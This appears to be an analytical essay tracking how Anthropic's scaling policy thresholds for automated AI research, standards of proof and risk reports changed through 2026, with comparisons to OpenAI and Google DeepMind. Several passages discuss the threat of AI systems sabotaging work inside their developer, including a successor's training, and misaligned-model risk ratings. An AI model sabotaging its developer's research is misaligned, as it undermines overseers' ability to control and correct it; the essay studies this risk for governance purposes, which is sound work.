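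A fixed baseline also shows only how much danger AI has added since 2023, not how much one more release adds when competitors already offer similar models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats these two measures separately. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution to the total is small. If the company cites that small contribution to justify going ahead while risk across the industry is high, it has to set out that argument separately. Competitors' models can then influence the decision to release a model without changing the baseline for the risk finding.

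## Rewritten thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds for automated AI research concern what models do inside the company that builds them, whereas thresholds for weapons concern what an outsider could do with a model. If models take over enough of the work of making better models, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them. Anthropic has revised this threshold five times since 2023, more often than any other in its policy. In November 2026 it published two findings a day apart, one that its newest model had not met the threshold and one that the company itself had met it.

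| Version | Date | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Significantly advancing AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Replacing an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4); dramatic acceleration (AI R&D-5) |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace expected without AI |
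| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling both that pace and the fastest past pace |

### From self-copying models to research staff

Autonomous replication and adaptation is roughly the ability to acquire resources, copy oneself and get around obstacles without human help. In 2023, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model that could do this. In October 2024, it made the ability a checkpoint instead. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards, but does not require the safeguards to be in place. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

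A model that reached the checkpoint would therefore have crossed the 2023 threshold without crossing any threshold in the 2024 policy. Anthropic had changed the test even earlier, by replacing the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation. It acknowledged this in a review of the policy's first year, although the policy could be read as requiring an update to its text as well. Anthropic considered the new tasks a better measure of work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

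The 2024 version also introduced the first threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. A model crosses AI R&D-4 if it can do the work of an entry-level researcher who works only remotely. It crosses AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the growth in effective compute. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written case that it had addressed the risks from models pursuing their own goals. For AI R&D-5, it required at least ASL-4 security.

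Anthropic allowed itself to rule out both thresholds if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once models can do such tasks, staff have to judge instead whether a model could completely replace a junior colleague, and no single test settles that.

### The entry-level line and its two successors

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it was already finding the AI R&D-4 threshold hard to rule out. It promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that this precaution would not depend on an uncertain finding about that threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic published the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, together with its finding that the model had not crossed AI R&D-4. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the report, then reviewed it again after Anthropic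 revised it in early March.

Two weeks after the finding on Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold, AI R&D-4, in version 3.0, as part of a much wider rewrite. In 2025, Anthropic had described the danger behind AI R&D-4 as mainly AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company on their own. Anthropic kept this threat model in version 3.0 but gave it a separate sabotage threshold. An AI system meets that threshold if people rely on the system heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, it has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and it could plausibly use these to make a later catastrophe substantially more likely.

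AI R&D-4 therefore has two successors, one with its label and the other with its threat model, and their results differ. *Overview*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that in April 2026 Anthropic considered the sabotage threat model applicable to Mythos Preview, though it judged the risk very low. Anthropic also found that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research. Someone who follows only the findings labelled "R&D" would see "not crossed" in both February and April, and would miss that by April Anthropic was treating internal sabotage as a risk it had to argue was small.

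### What doubling the pace means

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities.

Productivity and the pace of progress can differ a lot, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to run. In an investigation of Anthropic published in November 2026, METR collected estimates from staff who used the company's most capable internal model. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as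 before. Informal polls are weak evidence, but even a quarter of the claimed gain would cross a threshold set at doubled productivity.

Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation for training and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth, so doubling the rate means growing 81-fold in one year, not 18-fold. In general, if effective compute normally grows by a factor of g each year, doubling the rate means growing by a factor of g². The 9-fold figure is an illustration, not an estimate of Anthropic's actual pace.

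Besides redefining "progress", version 3.1 changed the baseline from a fixed historical period to the pace Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, which nobody can observe directly. A model now also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. On its updates page, Anthropic called the new definition clearer and said that it did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic more accurately acknowledged "some substantive changes".

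Under the new baseline, AI can count as doubling the pace of progress even if progress is no faster than before. Suppose that progress from everything except AI slows from 9-fold to 3-fold a year, perhaps because computing power becomes harder to get. AI contributes another 3-fold, so the total stays at 9-fold. Without AI, that 9-fold gain would have taken two years (3 × 3) instead of one, so AI has doubled the pace.

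In version 3.4, Anthropic ruled out this case. The pace must now be double both the rate expected without AI and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic argued that if AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, there could be good reason to expect steady progress instead of further acceleration.

The table applies the three wordings to four hypothetical years, using an assumed past pace of 9-fold for both 2018 to 2024 and the fastest earlier period. It covers only the pace condition.

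| Growth without AI | AI's contribution | Total | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | Not reached | Reached | Not reached |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | 81-fold | Reached | Reached | Reached |
| 27-fold | 3-fold | 81-fold | Reached | Not reached | Not reached |

In the last row, most of the acceleration comes from sources other than AI, such as a surge in computing power. Growth without AI is 27-fold, so doubling the pace would require 27² = 729-fold growth. Version 3.0 is the least clear about this case because it refers to what "a model" could compress into a year, and here the model would not be the main cause of the acceleration.

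On pace alone, the version 3.1 threshold is neither harder nor easier to cross than the one in version 3.0. The version 3.4 threshold is harder to cross than the one in version 3.1, because Anthropic kept the first comparison, added a second, and strengthened another condition. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem likely. A finding of "crossed" under version 3.4 therefore also holds under version 3.1, but a finding of "not crossed" may not.

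### Findings from February to November 2026

| Date | Subject | Version | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2 | Not crossed (AI R&D-4) |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 | Not crossed |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 3.3 or 3.4 | Not crossed |
| August | Models in use on 15 July | 3.4 | Acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 2 November | Current models | 3.4 | None designated, but Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
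| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.4 | Not met, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Expected progress | 3.4 | Met |

Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February, is missing from the table because its conclusion on Opus 4.6 was about the level of risk. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

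The finding on Opus 5 may predate version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and set a threshold that is harder to reach. The timing matters less because a model below the version 3.1 threshold, which version 3.3 kept, is also below the new one. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing its research staff.

The "not crossed" findings had different grounds. *Overview* reports that in April, Anthropic's capability index showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where analysts placed the start of the faster trend. Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic credited the increase to advances by human researchers, so Mythos Preview did not meet the automation condition and stayed below the threshold. Anthropic was also less confident in this finding than in any earlier one.

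By August, the size of the acceleration had become the main issue. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August Risk Report, in which the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 acceleration but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. Anthropic's remaining reason for judging the threshold "not crossed" was that the acceleration fell short of a factor of 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently, because models were now getting top scores on its best task-based tests.

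METR had access to a private version of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from the private figures. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". The gap between 1.97 and the threshold of 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so either finding for July would have been reasonable.

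In a wider investigation that covered the period up to October and included models Anthropic had not released, METR estimated that progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Whether this is close to the threshold depends on AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused all of it, progress without AI would have continued at its old pace, and the actual pace is 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused only half of it, progress without AI would have risen to 1.45 times its old pace, and the actual pace is only 1.9 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. Both ratios would be higher if AI had already been speeding up research before October 2025, because the old pace would then be too high a baseline.

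Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless thought that the report and the wording of Anthropic's policy together showed that the company had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and points out that Anthropic's system cards had already given estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7. The estimate reached 1.9 once METR included the newest internal models.

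### How "observe or expect" allows both November findings

In its filing to investors for a stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In the original version, on 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might soon meet the threshold. In the third version, on 10 November, it removed the statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It said instead that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner quotes all three versions and the system card for Mythos 5.2, which is dated a day before the third.

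The two findings are compatible because Anthropic counts dramatic acceleration as having happened if it comes to "observe or expect" double the rate of progress. In the system card, Anthropic assessed one existing model, while in the filing it assessed where its research as a whole was heading. Mythos 5.2 can fall short of the threshold even if Anthropic expects its successors to double the pace.

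Including expectations makes sense for an early warning. Benchmark scores measure how good finished models are, and by the time several models show a faster trend, the research behind them is months old. METR learned of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. A company with such models can have good reason to expect acceleration that its public models don't yet show.

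However, outsiders can't check an expectation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted evidence included forecasts for future models. In the filing, Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish as promising a report on where the company stood against its policy.

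Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the system card's finding that the threshold was not met, because METR's estimate was about 1.9. The objection has some force, because the acceleration route concerns the pace of progress, to which many models contribute, and it is unclear what it would mean for a single model to meet it. If Anthropic already expected doubled progress on 9 November, it had met the threshold regardless of how Mythos 5.2 performed. The card's "not met" is easiest to defend if it means that Mythos 5.2 could not replace the research staff and had not caused the doubling by itself.

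Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses the automated research threshold. If the company meets the threshold through its expectations about future models, it is unclear whether any current model counts as highly capable. A separate commitment on delaying development if Anthropic has a clear lead avoids this problem because it also covers models that the company "will imminently develop".

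### Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.2 under both rule sets

| | Version 2.2 (AI R&D-4) | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not crossed (published) | Not crossed (inferred) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Probably "may have crossed" (inferred) | Not met (published, uncertain) |

The inference about Opus 4.6 is reliable because Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did not cross the version 3.1 threshold, and the version 3.4 threshold is harder to cross.

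Mythos 5.2 is harder to judge because nobody has published an assessment of whether it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. METR found that human researchers at Anthropic were still in control of the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. But entry-level researchers don't make those contributions either, so neither point shows that Mythos 5.2 couldn't do all their work.

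Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, which it could barely do for Opus 4.6. Mythos 5.2 is much more capable, and the task-based tests that might have helped to rule out a crossing no longer distinguish between the best models. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be able to make the same case for Mythos 5.2. Since version 2.2 treats unresolved doubt as a crossing, the missing cell is probably a 1.

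If so, the two published findings don't show a change that Anthropic would once have had to act on, as in the example with scores of 55 and 72. However, Anthropic's sabotage reports and Risk Reports have since covered much of the same danger.

The finding of 10 November doesn't fill the missing cell, because Anthropic met the new threshold through acceleration. AI could double the pace of research by assisting people without being able to do any one person's whole job. A model that met the new threshold by replacing every researcher would also cross the old one, since that is harder than replacing one entry-level researcher. The acceleration route is closer to AI R&D-5 than to AI R&D-4, so earlier findings on AI R&D-5 are a better comparison for the November finding.

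### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's autonomy threshold also started with models acting alone. Under the 2023 framework, a model reached High for model autonomy if it could carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards improving itself. One way to reach Critical was to do AI research with full autonomy. When OpenAI created the AI self-improvement category in 2025, it redefined High by the model's effect on its staff. Compared with a 2024 baseline, the model must help as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

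A model rated High for self-improvement would probably also meet the 2023 High threshold for model autonomy, because a model that works as well as a mid-career engineer should be able to handle open-ended tasks on a production codebase. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated High for self-improvement in November 2026, would also have been rated High for model autonomy, two levels above GPT-4.5's Low rating of February 2025.

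OpenAI's High threshold is based on how much a model helps researchers, which is close to the productivity interpretation that Anthropic ruled out in version 3.1. The ratings of "High" for GPT-6.2 Astra and "not met" for Mythos 5.2 therefore don't show that OpenAI's model is better at AI research. If Anthropic's staff are even roughly right about their own productivity, the company's best internal models would probably reach OpenAI's High threshold too.

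A model now reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, five times the normal rate would mean 9⁵-fold growth in a year, or about 59,000-fold. Anthropic's acceleration threshold is much lower, at twice the normal rate, so Anthropic could meet its own threshold long before reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold.

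Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, once described its threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In a later version, the company removed the figure and the dates and referred to substantial acceleration from historical rates.

Removing "2x" made findings harder to dispute, but it did not clearly make the threshold harder or easier to reach, because the figure was only an example. An outsider who measured a 1.9-fold acceleration at Google DeepMind could have compared it with the old figure, whereas the company could now reasonably decide either way whether the same result is substantial. "Historical rates" could also come to include 2025 and 2026, whose faster pace would raise the baseline.

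### Whether the threshold is too hard to define

Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps even more. It explains its revisions by saying that this aim "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The events of 2026 largely support this. The constant-pace case was a flaw in version 3.1, because a threshold for runaway progress should not be crossed in a year when progress did not speed up. But no wording of the threshold would have removed the uncertainty in the evidence. METR spent 11 weeks on its investigation with access to internal data, and its interval still ran from well below the threshold to well above it. METR also reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

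But the difficulty doesn't explain why Anthropic gave no findings under the old wording. Version 3.4 took effect a week before the coverage date of the August Risk Report, when the estimates were very close to the threshold. If METR's figure of 1.97 compares the pace in July with the past pace, Anthropic would have met the version 3.1 condition on pace, but not the version 3.4 one, had progress from sources other than AI fallen by just 1.5%. There may have been no such fall, and Anthropic's belief that factors other than AI had sped up progress in 2025 suggests the opposite. Anthropic could remove the doubt by publishing its estimate of the pace without AI.

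The defence is weakest for the entry-level threshold. Deciding whether a model can replace a junior researcher takes judgement, but it doesn't require estimating how fast AI would have progressed without AI help. In versions 3.0 to 3.4, Anthropic wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. AI R&D-4 was an earlier threshold of this kind, and Anthropic could have kept reporting on it, even if only as "cannot rule out", after it stopped using the threshold to decide which safeguards a model needed.

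## Changed standards of proof and units of assessment

A developer's findings can become hard to compare over time even if its thresholds stay the same. The developer can change how certain it must be before reporting that a threshold has been crossed, how it tests, or whether it assesses a single model or all its models together. Anthropic has made all three changes since 2023. OpenAI's 2025 biology findings are also hard to compare because of how the company handled uncertainty.

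### One trial, four findings

Suppose a model crosses a biology threshold if it raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by at least 30 percentage points. In a trial, 20 novices work with the model and 20 without it. Eleven novices succeed with the model (55%) and four succeed without it (20%), so the best estimate of the uplift is 35 points. With such small groups, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 20), or about 14 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 63 points.

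| Standard of proof | How the developer applies it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 35 is above 30 | Meets |
| Proof of danger | Part of the interval is below 30 | Does not meet |
| Proof of safety | Part of the interval is above 30 | Cannot rule out |
| Precaution | The developer adds safeguards without deciding | Treated as if it meets |

If the developer switched from the best estimate to proof of danger before its next release, the finding could change from "meets" to "does not meet" even if the new model were slightly more capable. More testing can also change a finding. With 1,000 novices in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about 31 to 39 points, and the finding would be "meets" under each of the first three standards.

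"Cannot rule out" covers everything between clearly safe and clearly dangerous, so a model can improve a great deal and still get the same finding. "Treated as if it meets" is even less informative, because the developer could have decided on it before running the trial. Counting unresolved doubt as a 1 in the four-cell table makes sense when the rules require the developer to act on doubt, but the cell stays empty when the precaution is voluntary.

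### Precautionary findings in 2025

Anthropic gave two different explanations for activating its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the opening paragraph of the announcement, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, it wrote that it could not clearly rule out the risk for Opus 4 as it had for every previous model. Under its policy, that was enough to require the safeguards. But Anthropic also wrote that it had acted "proactively", since the policy allowed stronger safeguards than it was sure a model needed, and that it wanted to refine the safeguards before they became necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these preparations as a response to the growing risk that future models would cross the threshold.

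The difference confused some readers. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished models that had reached ASL-3 from models it treated as if they had.

The first explanation is more useful for comparing models. Anthropic had determined that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Under the same threshold and burden of proof, it could not rule out that need for Opus 4, and it attributed this to improvements in the model's knowledge and abilities, which is evidence of progress. If Anthropic had only wanted to practise using its safeguards, activating them would not be evidence about the model. Anthropic still distinguished between models and between safety levels, ruling out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4 and the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4.

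OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that the company would treat the launch of ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs, as High for biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who couldn't be sure that the model had this ability but thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without strong safeguards.

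A lack of definitive evidence is compatible with anything from a faint suspicion to near certainty. OpenAI reported this lack in almost the same words for ChatGPT agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5, so the two findings don't show whether the GPT-5 model was any better at helping novices.

The change in OpenAI's finding between o3, which it rated below High in April 2025, and ChatGPT agent in July is also hard to interpret, even though the threshold's wording stayed the same. The two models are in the same family, but ChatGPT agent came with a browser and other tools, and OpenAI applied its finding to "this launch". The finding could have changed because the model was better, it had more tools, or OpenAI had become less tolerant of doubt. Test scores cannot easily settle this, since a model with web access can look up some of the answers.

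OpenAI warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more abilities. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model crosses a threshold, but to show that it does not, a developer also has to argue that its testers did not miss much of what the model can do. This helps explain why a finding that a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold tends to come before a finding that a model "meets" it, as happened when OpenAI assessed Astra's cyberattack abilities in 2026.

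### From proof of safety to belief

Anthropic changed its standard of proof in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under version 2.2, a threshold was treated as crossed if doubt remained about whether a model had crossed it. Version 3.4 has no such default. Anthropic instead promises to discuss in its Risk Reports "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds".

It still recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, but the argument is now that catastrophic harm is unlikely. A company can argue this about a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough. Under version 2.2, safeguards could not help show that a model was below a threshold.

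By itself, this change makes a threshold harder to cross. For example, Anthropic's uncertain finding of "not met" for Claude Mythos 5.2 would probably have counted as a crossing under the old standard, even if the threshold's wording were the same. The change matters less for the lower weapons threshold, because Anthropic still treats its leading models as having crossed it.

### Tests that Anthropic stopped fixing in advance

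Version 1.0 linked findings more closely to test results. For example, Anthropic considered a model to have reached ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks. To get early warning, Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute and promised to repeat the tests after every fourfold increase and every three months.

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and tests are run at every fourfold increase. With a sixfold buffer, the warning test triggers at 10 units. A model tested at 9 units does not trigger it, and the next test comes at 36 units, still below 60. Without the buffer, a model could pass a test at 59 units and reach 236 before the next one. The buffer also made a negative finding more precise, because a model that had not triggered the test was, in principle, at least a factor of six below the dangerous level.

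In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the prespecified tests with an affirmative case, which is an argument, based on all the evidence, that a model is far enough below a threshold. Anthropic kept the fourfold increase in effective compute as a trigger for a full assessment but extended the three-month interval to six months. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much test results might improve.

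Anthropic said that tests written in advance might miss new risks or trigger long before a model was dangerous, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also changed the three-month testing interval, which it said had led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It dropped the buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to support a precise figure.

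Anthropic had also failed to follow version 1.0 exactly. Anthropic disclosed four shortfalls, all of which it considered a minimal risk to safety:

- It finished its latest evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step.
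- It had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three-day delay does not affect comparisons, but the missing techniques do, because adding them in the next round would raise scores even for an unchanged model. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have missed much. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* disagrees, quoting Anthropic's own expectation, in its evaluation report on Claude 3, that the testers had "substantially under-elicited" the model's capabilities. An Anthropic employee replied that the model was so far below the thresholds that better testing would not have pushed it over them. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* also considers a crossing unlikely. The finding that the model did not cross the thresholds is therefore probably sound, but its scores are a poor baseline for measuring later change.

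Even the prespecified tests were less exact than they appeared. A commenter on the same post notes that Anthropic's autonomy test used only five tasks to represent a much wider range. If a model can do exactly half of all such tasks, a test that requires it to pass three of five random ones will miss it half the time. Anthropic may have made up for this by counting a task as passed even if the model succeeded in only one attempt in ten. Version 1.0 also allowed Anthropic to replace a test that a model had already triggered if it decided the test was too cautious, as long as it updated the policy before it continued training.

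The 2024 change made thresholds neither harder nor easier to cross overall. A model might trigger a fixed test even though other evidence shows it is safe, and would then count as a crossing only under the first version. Another might fall just short of triggering the test, but count as a crossing under the second version because its testers cannot make a convincing case that it is safe. Requiring an affirmative case probably gives better protection, because a developer can't rely on a test it knows is weak. But outsiders would find the assessment harder to repeat, since two teams can build different cases from the same results.

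The longer interval also means more models rely on findings about their predecessors. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that Anthropic promised only to check "routinely" whether six months had passed. If it checked after five and a half months and then again two months later, the full assessment would start late. The Anthropic employee's comments interpreted the policy as requiring a full assessment at least every six months.

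### When models pass most of the tests

A test stops being useful for comparing models once every new model gets an almost perfect score. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so these tests could no longer show whether the risk was high or low. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models become available before such a trial ends.

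Staff judgement can fill the gap, but it is hard to measure consistently. In its first Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its employees used Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about this risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that changes the result by five percentage points in a survey of 20 people.

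METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but mainly because of evidence from outside the survey. Its own evaluations had since shown that Opus 4.6 was incapable of research in key domains, and no one had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. Anthropic's finding was probably right, but its survey is a weak baseline for later models. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. These changes would improve the next survey but make its results harder to compare with the first.

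### From models to safeguards to the whole company

In 2023, an AI Safety Level could describe a model. Anthropic classified Claude 2 as ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. According to a footnote, the levels referred mainly to safety measures, but for convenience a model could be called "ASL-3" if its abilities required ASL-3 measures. After October 2024, the term referred only to the measures. Under Version 3.0, Anthropic's assessments began to focus mainly on the overall level of risk.

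| Date | Statement | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Claude 2 is ASL-2 | The model's abilities |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 has ASL-3 safeguards | The protections around the model |
| August 2026 | The risk from misaligned models is "low" | The risk that remains with protections in place |

ASL-2 is a capability finding and ASL-3 is a decision about safeguards, so the move between them can't be read as a change on one scale. The original levels also depended on more than a model's abilities. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to lower a model from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere, but not just because competitors had released similar models.

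Anthropic tried assessing its models as a group before it rewrote the policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covered all the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and found the risk from harmful actions by them very low but "not fully negligible". Version 3.0 of the policy required regular assessments of this kind, called Risk Reports.

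Each report now has a coverage date, and Anthropic must publish the report within 30 days of that date. It introduced this rule in version 3.4 so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. The August 2026 report describes the situation on 15 July and came out on 14 August, the last day allowed. Claude Opus 5 came out between those dates, so the report did not have to cover it. Mowshowitz comments in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

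The reports also cover some models that never get a system card. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model in the August report that appears to be more powerful than the best Mythos model and that Anthropic does not plan to release. A series built only from system cards would omit this model and might understate how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

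However, a company-wide rating can change for reasons unrelated to capability. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for non-novel chemical and biological weapons when it disclosed the gap. The rating changed because Anthropic had learned that its protection was weaker than it thought, not because the models had become better at biology.

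The rating for misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low" in the same report. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These incidents are relevant to risk because they show what models do in practice, but the higher rating doesn't measure how much more capable the models had become. Version 3.4 requires an assessment of every model within a report's scope, but Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, so a group rating may not show which model is responsible.

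### A threshold that a model can cross through use

Version 3.0's sabotage threshold, which covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, depends partly on how heavily people rely on a model and how much access they give it.

Suppose a company first uses a model to suggest small corrections to code. Six months later, the same model reviews most of the code and helps run the training of its successor. It may now cross the threshold without having learned anything new. It could drop back below the threshold if the company restricted the model's access, and this would be a real improvement in safety.

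The finding therefore depends on the model (m), the rules (r) and how the company uses the model (u), and can be written as D(m, r, u). With an older and a newer version of each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible findings, and a developer typically publishes two of them. If the model and rules stay the same, heavier use changes the finding by D(m₁, r₁, u₂) − D(m₁, r₁, u₁).

This also means readers can't infer a missing finding from an older model's result. If an older model crosses a threshold based only on ability, a newer model that is at least as capable must cross it too. But a more capable model might stay below the misalignment threshold because hardly anyone uses it yet.

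It still makes sense for the threshold to include how a model is used. A model can't sabotage its successor's training if it has no part in it, so a threshold based only on ability would miss much of what makes this kind of model dangerous. But forecasters measuring progress in AI capabilities should not treat crossing the threshold as evidence of greater capability unless Anthropic also reports how the model's use has changed.

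### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic argued that the old system had worked well in some ways, pushing the company to build stronger safeguards and encouraging competitors to publish frameworks of their own. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement about the danger, but this mostly did not happen. The thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected, and evaluation science could not establish whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic could still add safeguards as a precaution, but its own uncertainty made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act.

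Anthropic's other main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protection, the least careful companies would set the pace. Some of the strongest safeguards might also be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. It therefore separated what it would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

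If Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, keeping the old thresholds would have produced a long run of "cannot rule out" findings that showed little about progress. But this ambiguity is a stronger reason to improve the tests than to drop the default for doubtful cases. The argument about competitors explains why Anthropic might change what it does after a model crosses a threshold, but not why it would change how it decides whether a model has crossed one.

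Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI reacted negatively to version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried most about the loss of Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They also thought it was better to be honest about constraints than to retain promises the company would not keep, and they valued the Risk Reports, especially their coverage of internal models.

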